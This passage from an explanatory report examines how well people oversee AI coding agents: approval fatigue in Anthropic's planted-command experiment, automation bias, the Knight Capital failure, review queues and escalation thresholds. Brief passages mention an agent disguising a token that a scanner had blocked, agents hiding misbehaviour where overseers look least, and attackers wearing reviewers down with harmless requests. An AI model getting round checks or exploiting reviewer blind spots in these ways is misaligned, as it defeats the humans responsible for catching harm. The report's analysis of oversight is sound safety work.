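| Restoring a snapshot the next morning | Several hours, including a second billing run | Permanent loss of the data on volume 31 | Late invoices and possible double charges |

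## How often do people catch a dangerous action?

Approving the agent's 40 deletions one by one saves volume 31 only if the engineer notices that deleting it is a mistake. Pausing the agent or taking over from it also depends on someone noticing the problem. In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct measurement of how often people do.

### One dangerous command per person

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users clicked "approve" a lot and gradually stopped paying close attention. In August the company announced that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans. In this mode, a program called a classifier allows or blocks each tool call instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026)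 supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 people.

A research vendor hired the testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the experiment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of a single permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no effect because only the text had changed.

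People blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

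Of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, people caught about 5%. If every command had needed approval from both a person and the classifier, 943 (89.6%) would have been stopped, hardly more than with the classifier alone. People might do better if they saw only a few doubtful commands a day, but the experiment didn't test that.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but it doesn't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

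### A test with nothing at stake

The sample is large enough to keep the 95% confidence interval for the human rate narrow, at roughly 12% to 16%. It is harder to know how well the result applies to an engineer at work.

The experiment probably made people look worse at catching dangerous actions than they are. None of the testers' own code was at risk, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. Anyone who wanted to finish the session also had a reason to keep clicking. An engineer who would have to explain a failed billing run would presumably check more carefully.

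But the testers also knew they were under evaluation, and the planted command was obviously dangerous. The call that deletes volume 31 looks like the 39 harmless ones, so an engineer could read all of it and still approve it. On their own systems, people may well catch more than 13.6% of obviously dangerous commands, but a smaller share of those that are dangerous only because of some fact about the company.

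The testers' expertise matters too, because someone has to recognise a destructive command to refuse it. Anthropic describes them as "professional testers" in its text but as developers in its chart caption, and these could be quite different groups.

Each person met only one planted command, so the experiment can't show how detection varies between people. Everyone may have about a 14% chance of catching a dangerous command, or one person in seven may read every prompt while the others read none. In the second case, a company should look for the careful readers. The fall from 17% to 5% also comes from comparing different people at different points, not the same people over time. If quick clickers were more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt before the dangerous one appeared, part of the fall came from having more of them in the later group.

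Anthropic doesn't report the experiment's false-positive rate, the share of harmless commands that the people or the classifier blocked. A reviewer who blocked every command would have scored 100% on catching dangerous ones. The article also describes the commands only as clearly dangerous, so readers can't tell whether the classifier's developers had designed it to stop commands of those kinds.

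Anthropic sells Claude Code, paid for the study and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The same announcement reported that business customers who use auto mode propose about 25% more code changes. Anthropic therefore had good reason to want a low human score. The figures may still be right, but Anthropic's interest in the result makes an independent repetition more valuable, and none appears to exist yet. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour and points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also calls for independent confirmation, but of a different claim in the announcement, about attacks hidden in material that the agent reads.

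For its other comparison, in May and June 2026, Anthropic took real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the sessions for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

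Unlike the testers, these users had something to lose. However, they were not randomly assigned to a mode, and the percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged more trivial matters in auto mode, its share of serious harm would be lower even if the classifier had prevented nothing.

### Prompts, plans and interruptions in everyday use

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer commands that users would want to refuse.

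A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention by itself. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. A user who refused 3% would be refusing mostly for other reasons, because at most one in 30 of the refused prompts could be dangerous. The planted commands are better evidence because the experimenters knew which prompt people should have refused.

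Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules were broad, such as allowing any Python program to run, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

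Users appear much more critical of plans, and reject 39% of them. But people reject plans for many reasons, so this rate doesn't show that they spot dangers in a plan that they would miss in a prompt. The storage engineer might never think about billing and still reject a clean-up plan, because they want to begin with another environment or would rather archive the volumes than delete them.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests that much of this is ordinary direction of the work. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. People reviewing a plan are deciding what to do, while those answering a permission prompt are mostly deciding how to do it. To find out whether people detect more danger in plans, someone would have to plant a dangerous step in a plan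 and count how many users object.

Users can also let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.)

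Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, but there are other explanations. A newcomer can refuse a step when the approval prompt appears, while someone whose agent doesn't wait for approval has to interrupt it. The most experienced group is also unusual, because the analysis covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025 and appeared in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

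An interruption doesn't prove that someone saw a danger. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which could include stopping a harmful step. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Anthropic's model sorted these reasons, and none of the common categories separates out dangerous actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted.

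In other companies' agents that use Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. This may be because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. However, some customers may review the work later in ways that Anthropic can't observe.

### Why capable people stop noticing

Research on people who supervise automated systems is decades older than AI agents, and its usual starting point is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of automation* (1983). As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, operators' skills and awareness decline as the automated system becomes more capable, so they are least prepared when they most need to intervene.

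At the storage company, an engineer who cleans up volumes by hand has to look each one up, and after a few months knows that some idle-looking volumes belong to nightly jobs. Once an agent takes over, the engineer loses that practice and knows less about the volumes, but the company still expects them to recognise the unusual one.

A person can keep their skills and still not know what is currently happening. People tend to lose situation awareness, the perception and comprehension of what matters around them, when they move from doing a task to watching it. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) called the consequence the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Even an excellent engineer who returns from lunch to a half-finished clean-up must first work out which volumes are gone, which calls are pending and what the agent was assuming, while the agent keeps working.

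Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, is a separate difficulty. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls on its public interface appear irreversible, so someone who approves every call would see about one apparently irreversible action in every 125 calls, and most of those would be intentional. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users lose the ability to engage effectively with a system that seldom needs them, citing a study of people supervising several unmanned vehicles.

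The fall from 17% to 5% fits both a loss of vigilance and the formation of a habit. After answering the same dialogue box the same way 50 times, people may click before they have read it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a quick, automatic mode of thinking and a slow, deliberate one, and note that people do not easily switch to the slow one in the middle of a task. A rest should help a tired reviewer, but a reviewer acting from habit may need a prompt that looks different or that they can't answer with the usual click.

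### Agreeing with a confident agent

Someone who is rested, skilled and reading carefully may still accept a wrong answer because a machine gave it, which is called automation bias. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments in which Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro tested a form of this bias on 3,132 people in July 2026. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. Some saw a deliberately wrong AI suggestion.

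When people saw the AI's suggestion, they admitted ignorance far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Some loss of accuracy was inevitable, because following the suggestion always led to an error. Real agents are usually right, so following them is usually sensible. The rise in confidence is more troubling, as is the finding that paying for correct answers and penalizing wrong ones only slightly weakened the pattern. This is indirect evidence that having something at stake would not, by itself, have made Anthropic's testers reliable.

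Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin ran an experiment closer to professional work, reported in Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Fifty analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for farms. They had to make four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers had secretly instructed each agent to favour one randomly chosen option and to argue for it without distorting the data.

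The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence. This matches the agent deciding about 72% of the choices outright, if the rest split evenly. Analysts who had stated a preference beforehand switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, and in 6% when it agreed.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the experiment measured the agent's influence rather than whether people missed a danger. The influence on the final recommendation was also weaker. TecnoAndroid reports that 54% of analysts recommended extending the programme when the agent favoured that, compared with 36% when it didn't, and that the overall effect was not statistically significant at the conventional threshold in the main analysis. According to UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases*,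 Anthropic acknowledges that the study covered a single task and that the researchers had deliberately made the agents take sides.

According to Mediafax, 77% of the analysts later reused the agent's arguments in writing to justify at least one choice, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% credited the agent. Just over half of those who answered a closing questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Similarly, if the storage company asks its engineer to record why the deletions are safe, the engineer may simply copy the agent's reason, "no machine has these volumes mounted".

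### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues think these problems reinforce one another. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They want developers and employers to give those human needs the same priority as the agent's capabilities.

Some of the evidence the paper cites concerns tasks other than overseeing agents, including an observational study of the risk that doctors lose skill at colonoscopy after working with AI, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The observational study can't rule out the effects of other changes in the clinics, and writing an essay is very different from checking a tool call. Research on developers who use coding agents is more relevant, and describes them as "cognitively distant"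 from the code they have to review. The paper also relies on personal accounts, including blog posts and an anonymous Reddit post, which show that some people find the work numbing but not how many errors they miss.

The claim of lasting decline in people who oversee agents is therefore still an inference. Anthropic's experiment found worse detection later in a session, but a night's sleep might reverse that. To establish a lasting loss, researchers would have to plant errors for the same reviewers over many months and compare those reviewers with people who kept doing the task by hand. The paper's feedback loop between approvals by tired reviewers and smoother summaries is even more speculative, as is its suggestion that agents could learn what an overseer is unlikely to inspect and confine misbehaviour to those areas. Agents can conceal failures without modelling what a particular person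 pays attention to.

The evidence is stronger that knowing the task helps people recover from trouble. Anthropic found that among Claude Code sessions with clear signs of failure along the way, 15% of those with expert users ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those with novices. The comparison adjusts for the kind and value of the work, but experts may differ from novices in other ways, and a model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts. If agents do erode this knowledge over time, people may recover from trouble less often.

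Mitchell and colleagues argue that adapting to agents is different from adapting to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a longer plan unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents improve. The difference between the tools is real, but the prediction about speed is harder to assess. Experienced Claude Code users have clearly changed how they supervise, but nobody has measured whether they catch more dangerous actions as a result.

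### Friction, rest and a second reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies from research on automation and interface design, and add a few of their own. They cite studies for many of these remedies but report no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell which would help most with agents.

Deliberate friction makes the person think before they can approve. The engineer might have to record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The paper cites experiments by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which such interventions reduced overreliance on AI, and early evidence that users like these systems less.

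Deciding first seems to offer only partial protection, since analysts who already had a preference still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Written answers may repeat the agent's reasoning. For the storage job, a factual question that the engineer has to check another system to answer, such as "which job last mounted each of these volumes?", would probably work better than asking for reasons.

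Friction also fails if people can switch it off. The rules and bypass modes in Claude Code exist largely because users found the prompts tiresome. Gusto, which Anthropic lists as a customer, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely. It makes sense to save friction for a few consequential actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and reviewers can do that better when they haven't already answered 50 other prompts that day.

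Breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts are meant to counter fatigue, but Anthropic's figures suggest that their benefit is limited. A break that fully restored a tester's attention would raise detection from 5% to about 17%, so most dangerous commands would still get through. Rotation may do more if people alternate between supervising the agent and doing the same work themselves, because that also preserves their skill. An engineer who did last month's clean-up by hand has a fair chance of remembering the billing volume. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of practice, though the colonoscopy study they cite is evidence of skill loss, not evidence that practice prevents it.

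Separating roles means that the person who checks the agent doesn't benefit from a quick approval. At the storage company, a colleague who isn't measured on closed tickets could review the deletions. This removes a motive for carelessness, but the colleague can still miss things. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, together they would catch about 25%, and it would take about 15 such reviewers to match the classifier's 89%. In practice they would do worse, because colleagues tend to overlook the same things and each may count on the others to look. Separation seems most useful when the second person knows something the first does not, such as how billing works.

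### Planting errors to measure detection

To find out how many dangerous actions its reviewers would catch, a company can plant some, as Anthropic's vendor did. Approval logs don't show this. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries and cite research on airport baggage screening, where software adds images of fictional threats to X-rays of real bags. If a reviewer misses a canary, the company could give them a break, different duties or more training.

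Measuring one engineer's detection rate usefully can take weeks. Suppose an engineer answers 100 prompts a day and one of them is a canary. If the true detection rate is near 13.6%, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 45 canaries, or nine working weeks. A team of ten could reach that number in a week by pooling their results, but the pooled rate would not show who is struggling. Small samples can make someone look better or worse than they are. Someone with a 13.6% detection rate has about a 23% chance of missing ten canaries in a row, so they may be no worse than a colleague who caught two.

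Reviewers may have stopped reading if their review times shrink while the approval rate stays the same, or don't grow when the agent's actions become more complex. Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Tracking these signs is less intrusive and takes less work than using canaries, but the results are more ambiguous because reviewers also get faster as they gain expertise.

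All of this is workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges, and an employer could reuse the data to rate staff. Once people's jobs depend on catching canaries, they have a reason to learn to recognize canaries rather than real dangers. A planted command to erase the whole production database would show whether engineers read their prompts at all. To test whether they would stop the deletion of volume 31, the company would have to add one recently used volume to a list of idle ones to be deleted, and have the harness block its deletion whatever the engineer answers.

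## What happens when agents act faster than people can review?

Even an engineer who would recognise every dangerous action may not have time to stop it. When someone monitors a running agent, it keeps acting until they stop it, so the harm depends on how quickly they react. Someone who approves actions one at a time can take as long as they like over one request, but can review only so many in an hour. A quicker stop button helps the person monitoring, while a second approver helps reduce the backlog of requests.

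### Actions completed before a stop

The agent keeps working while a person reacts. If it acts at a steady rate, it completes this many actions before it stops:

```
actions before the stop =
    action rate × (detection delay + decision delay + halting delay)
```

Suppose an agent takes one action every 2 seconds. Its operator notices a problem after 300 seconds, spends 180 seconds deciding what to do, and needs another 10 seconds to halt the agent. The agent completes 245 actions during this 490-second delay. If 50 agents follow the same faulty instruction and stop after the same delay, they complete 12,250 actions in total.

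In this example, halving the halting delay would prevent two or three actions, while an alert that cut detection time to 60 seconds would prevent 120. A company can also speed up the decision by making part of it in advance, for instance with a rule that anyone on the team may pause an agent without asking.

In the storage clean-up, the total delay has to be under nine seconds to save volume 31. An operator who needs 490 seconds could save it only if the harness spaced the deletions more than 16 seconds apart. The 40 deletions would then take about 11 minutes instead of 12 seconds, which hardly matters for a clean-up. For a coding agent that makes 1,000 calls, the same spacing would add about four and a half hours.

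The number of actions is only a rough guide to the damage, since an agent can read 245 files without causing harm but do serious harm with one deletion. The formula also assumes that somebody eventually notices the problem.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Stock traders faced this problem before AI agents existed. On August 1, 2012, a 45-minute software fault cost Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of US share trading, more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of them.

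Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched it on. The function had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code without retesting the function. When the new type of order arrived with that setting, the eighth server kept sending smaller orders even after the customer's order was complete.

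The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, an average of about 1,500 per second. At that rate, stopping it after one minute would still have allowed about 89,000 trades.

Knight's staff had a chance to find the fault before trading began. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and described the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and employees generally didn't review them.

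When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring screen showed trades only after they had happened, fell behind when trading was heavy, gave no automatic alerts and did not display the account's limit. But much of the delay came after staff had noticed the problem. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers then began to make the same error.

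Knight's account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. That averages about $2.5 million per second over 45 minutes, so enforcing the limit automatically could have stopped the orders in about one second.

### Automatic limits and pauses in stock markets

A federal rule already required brokers to have such limits. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also reject orders that exceed price or size limits, individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

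In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff explain that a broker can meet this requirement with manual checks only if people handle the order by hand until the trade is complete. If any electronic system helps to execute the trade, the pre-trade checks must be automatic because, the staff say, errors in fast automated processes can compound rapidly. The broker must also be able to monitor the controls directly and, with narrow exceptions, be the only party that can adjust them during the day.

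Knight had some automatic controls. One capped the price of an order, but it did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. The router lacked a check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. That check would have caught the fault whatever its cause, because 212 incoming orders should not produce millions of outgoing ones.

Markets also have circuit breakers, which restrict or halt trading when prices move too far. In June 2010, the SEC approved a trial of five-minute pauses for individual stocks. In May 2012, two months before Knight's failure, it approved a mechanism called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses. The pause lasts five minutes and gives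 buyers and sellers time to assess the situation, according to *Guardrails for Market Volatility* by FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers. The exchange can extend the pause by another five minutes. Separate rules halt the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m., and for the rest of the day if it falls by 20%.

Circuit breakers respond to prices, so they are a poor substitute for limits on a single firm. Knight traded 154 stocks, and the SEC identified 37 in which Knight dominated trading and the price moved by more than 10%. A circuit breaker set at 10% would have left most of the 154 stocks trading.

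Pauses are also less useful when few people are available to act during them. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves price bands for overnight trading, which the exchanges expect to introduce on December 6, 2026. The bands will generally be set 20% above and below recent prices, and a stock that reaches one will not pause automatically. An exchange can still halt a stock at its discretion, and it then stays closed until the overnight session ends, when more traders are likely to be active.

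### What agents can and cannot borrow from markets

A company can copy the placement of these controls by putting a limit in the harness just before calls go out, connecting it to something that can refuse those calls, and preventing the agent from changing it. A limit of ten deletions an hour, for example, would delay the deletion of volume 31 by three hours.

Choosing what to limit is harder. A broker can add up the value of its share orders from their prices and quantities and compare the total with its capital, but agents' actions have no common unit. Changing one access permission may do more harm than editing a thousand files. Knight's fault was obvious from the number of orders alone, but deleting volume 31 looks no different from deleting its neighbours. If volume 31 had been among the first ten on the list, the hourly limit would not have delayed its deletion.

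A limit on orders would have stopped Knight's router because it had no other way to trade, but an agent that is blocked may look for another way, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it disguised a token that a scanner had blocked. A limit on one deletion tool is therefore weaker than a limit on the credential that every deletion method requires.

Stopping an agent can also leave a task half done, whereas a broker that rejects an order usually stays in the position it was in before. But an agent's mistakes can be harder to reverse. Knight could sell its unwanted shares, though at a large loss, while a company can't buy back deleted data.

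### How a queue of approvals grows

An approval gate makes the agent wait for a person's decision before it acts, but the requests can pile up. In a hypothetical company, 50 agents each make 20 calls an hour, and a person needs an average of 30 seconds to review one. Reviewing all 1,000 calls would take 500 minutes, which is more than eight people can do in an hour, even without breaks. Nine reviewers could manage it, but each would answer about 890 requests in an eight-hour shift.

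Suppose software approves 90% of the calls and sends the other 10% to one reviewer, who receives 100 requests an hour and can handle 120 on average. A queue still forms because the requests arrive unevenly and some take longer than others.

The simplest model of this, called M/M/1, has one reviewer, requests that arrive at random, and review times that vary randomly around their average. The mean time from request to decision is

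```
mean delay = 1 / (capacity − arrival rate)
```

With capacity for 120 reviews an hour and 100 requests arriving, the mean delay is 1/20 of an hour, or 3 minutes, including the review itself. If arrivals rise 15%, to 115 an hour, the mean delay quadruples to 1/5 of an hour, or 12 minutes. At 120 or more, the queue has no stable length and tends to keep growing. In this model, one request in 20 takes more than three times the mean, which is about 9 minutes at 100 arrivals an hour and 36 minutes at 115.

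At 115 requests an hour, an average of 23 are open at any time. If each one blocks an agent, nearly half the agents are idle. Real queues would be somewhat shorter because blocked agents make no new requests, which in effect would slow the agents down to the reviewer's pace.

Bursts of requests can cause longer delays than the model predicts. Agents that share a password or a supplier can all run into the same problem at once. If 50 extra requests arrive together while the usual 100 an hour continue, the reviewer has spare capacity for only 20 an hour and needs about two and a half hours to clear the backlog.

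A busy reviewer can shorten the queue by spending less time on each request. At 115 requests an hour, cutting the average review from 30 seconds to 25 raises capacity from 120 requests an hour to 144 and reduces the mean delay from 12 minutes to about two. A manager who sees only the length of the queue would mistake this for an improvement. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, recommends tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one, and how many planted errors they catch. It warns that oversight can be overloaded long before any specific failure gets through.

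### When escalating more catches less

Attention also declines as people answer more requests, as Anthropic's planted commands showed. A company that escalates more actions may therefore catch fewer dangerous ones. Turan modelled this with a reviewer whose reliability depends on how many requests they have already answered:

```
r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))
```

Here *r(n)* is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action after *n* reviews, and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per review, reaches 20% at the 65th review, and stays there.

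Turan wrote 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to the simulated reviewer. Turan then varied the threshold to find the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through.

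| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at the best rate | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, if every action is escalated, nearly half of them reach a reviewer who misses four out of five dangerous ones. At the best escalation rate, some dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer is more alert for the others. If the reviewer never tired, escalating everything would be safest.

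Turan assumed the decline in reliability, without fitting the formula to measurements of people, and acknowledges that the main result follows directly from this assumption. The simulation overstates the reviewer's reliability by having them start out perfect, and understates it by never letting them recover with rest. The set contains mostly hard cases, so the software's risk scores were poor and the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary work.

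The safety labels themselves are debatable. Turan asked language models to judge the same actions while playing three reviewer personas. The personas agreed only moderately (a score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The most cautious called 45 actions safe, and the most pragmatic called 87 safe. Because the reviewers were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how much real engineers would disagree.

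A filter that sends the reviewer 80% of the dangerous actions is better than escalating everything only if reviewing everything would cut the reviewer's detection rate by more than a fifth. In Anthropic's experiment, the detection rate was more than two-thirds lower after 50 prompts than early in a session.

Suppose that ten calls in 1,000 are dangerous and the filter escalates 100 calls, including eight of the dangerous ones. Suppose also that the dangerous calls are spread evenly among those the reviewer sees, and that the reviewer, like Anthropic's testers, catches about 17% of them in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. On average, the reviewer would catch about 0.9 dangerous calls with the filter and 0.6 when reviewing all 1,000. Escalating fewer calls helps in this example, but about nine of the ten dangerous calls get through either way.

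A little direct evidence suggests that selective review helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment on agents that misbehaved covertly. Sending people only selected cases increased detection by about 15% over sending them everything, at the same false-positive rate of 1%. This figure comes from a single comparison.

An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by making an agent send many harmless requests before a malicious one. Turan simulated this with a reviewer capacity of 25. When the software escalated 88% of routine actions, the reviewer approved the malicious action 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. When it escalated 26%, the attack began to work only after about 100 harmless actions.

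*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that a surge in escalations automatically trigger either tighter limits on what the agent may do or a requirement for a second approver. Tighter limits seem the better response because they reduce the number of requests. A second approver adds work when reviewers have the least time for it.

### Choosing which requests to escalate

Many systems escalate a case when its risk score is above a fixed threshold or between two thresholds. Social media companies have used this approach for years because they could never review everything. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. They argue that fixed thresholds waste reviewers' time when the numbers of posts and available reviewers keep changing. The same threshold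 sends reviewers fewer cases than they could handle in a quiet hour and creates a long queue in a busy one.

Their alternative sends a post to a person only if the benefit of review, suitably weighted, is greater than the harm from making other posts wait. The benefit is the loss that review would avoid compared with the better automatic decision, either keeping the post or removing it. The rule estimates the harm from delay by counting the posts of the same type already waiting, so as that queue grows, a post needs a larger benefit to be sent for review.

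The same reasoning applies to the storage agent. Suppose one idle-looking volume in 40 is in use, deleting it costs the company $10,000, and deleting any other saves $5. Letting every deletion run costs an average of $250 per call in damage, while refusing them all costs $4.88 per call in lost savings. Without a review, the software should refuse, so a perfect review is worth at most $4.88. That justifies 30 seconds of somebody's time when the queue is empty, but perhaps not when 20 requests are waiting.

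Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers always discover whether a post is harmful. This assumption matters greatly for the storage agent. If its reviewer approves every harmless deletion, review beats automatic refusal only when the reviewer approves less than about 2% of the dangerous ones ($4.88 divided by $250). The people in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the planted commands. Automatic refusal may therefore be better than asking a person who is unlikely to spot the problem when refusing an action does little harm and wrongly approving it does a lot.

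The average risk of a type of action can also be a poor guide to whether it needs review. Lykouris and Weng point out that a type with a clearly acceptable average risk may vary so much from case to case that it deserves more attention than a borderline type that varies little. For example, changing a configuration file may nearly always be harmless but occasionally take a service offline.

Another problem is that the company learns only from the cases people review. If the software wrongly treats some type of call as safe, no reviewer sees those calls, so nobody corrects the mistake. Lykouris and Weng reserve some review time for the cases the software would learn most from. The company with 50 agents could also have someone check a random 1% of the 900 calls that run automatically each hour. Those nine checks would take less than five minutes.

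Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews over 1,000 tasks. A plausible explanation is that the second system's uncertain cases were easier to identify. A company choosing between agents should therefore ask how much review each needs to reach the required reliability.

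### What each remedy costs

When agents produce more requests than people can review, the company can slow the agents, limit the size of their actions, group actions into plans, hire reviewers or escalate fewer actions. The table compares these options for the 50 agents, assuming a review takes 30 seconds, or two minutes for a plan of 20 calls.

| Option | Effect on review | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow each agent from 20 calls an hour to two | One person can review every call | Tasks take about ten times as long |
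| Limit the size or number of actions | The review load stays the same, but each mistake can do less damage | Large legitimate jobs stop, and small harmful actions still run |
| Approve plans of 20 calls | Fewer than two people's work instead of more than eight | One careless approval covers 20 calls, some of which may depend on facts not yet known |
| Hire more reviewers | Nine people can review every call | About 38 full-time staff for round-the-clock cover, and each still gets tired |
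| Escalate 10% of calls | One person can keep up, with a mean delay of 3 minutes | 900 calls an hour run without human review |

Hiring helps most when a queue is only slightly overloaded. If a second reviewer shares the queue of 115 requests an hour, the same kind of model gives a mean delay of about 39 seconds instead of 12 minutes. Each reviewer then has no request to answer for just over half the time. This spare time keeps the delay short and lets reviewers read difficult requests properly, although it may look wasteful to a manager.

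Many companies already keep the number of unsupervised steps low. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites Pan and colleagues' study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. If the 50 agents stopped after every ten calls, they would produce 100 requests an hour, which one person could handle in the simple queue. But at 30 seconds per request, that person would have three seconds to review each call.

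These measures work better if the company applies them only to the actions that matter most. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its public interface, the 50 agents make about eight such calls an hour. One reviewer could spend five minutes on each and have 20 minutes left. Only those eight calls would be delayed, by about 15 minutes on average. This depends on the harness correctly identifying the irreversible calls, and it wouldn't prevent harm from many small reversible actions that add up.

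The company also has to plan for more requests than its reviewers can handle. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer, based on the risk of the actions. When the workload exceeds that limit, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. At three in the morning there may be no extra reviewers available, so the harness should be able to slow or pause the agents by itself and hold unanswered requests until the morning shift.

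## Can an automated monitor do the first review?

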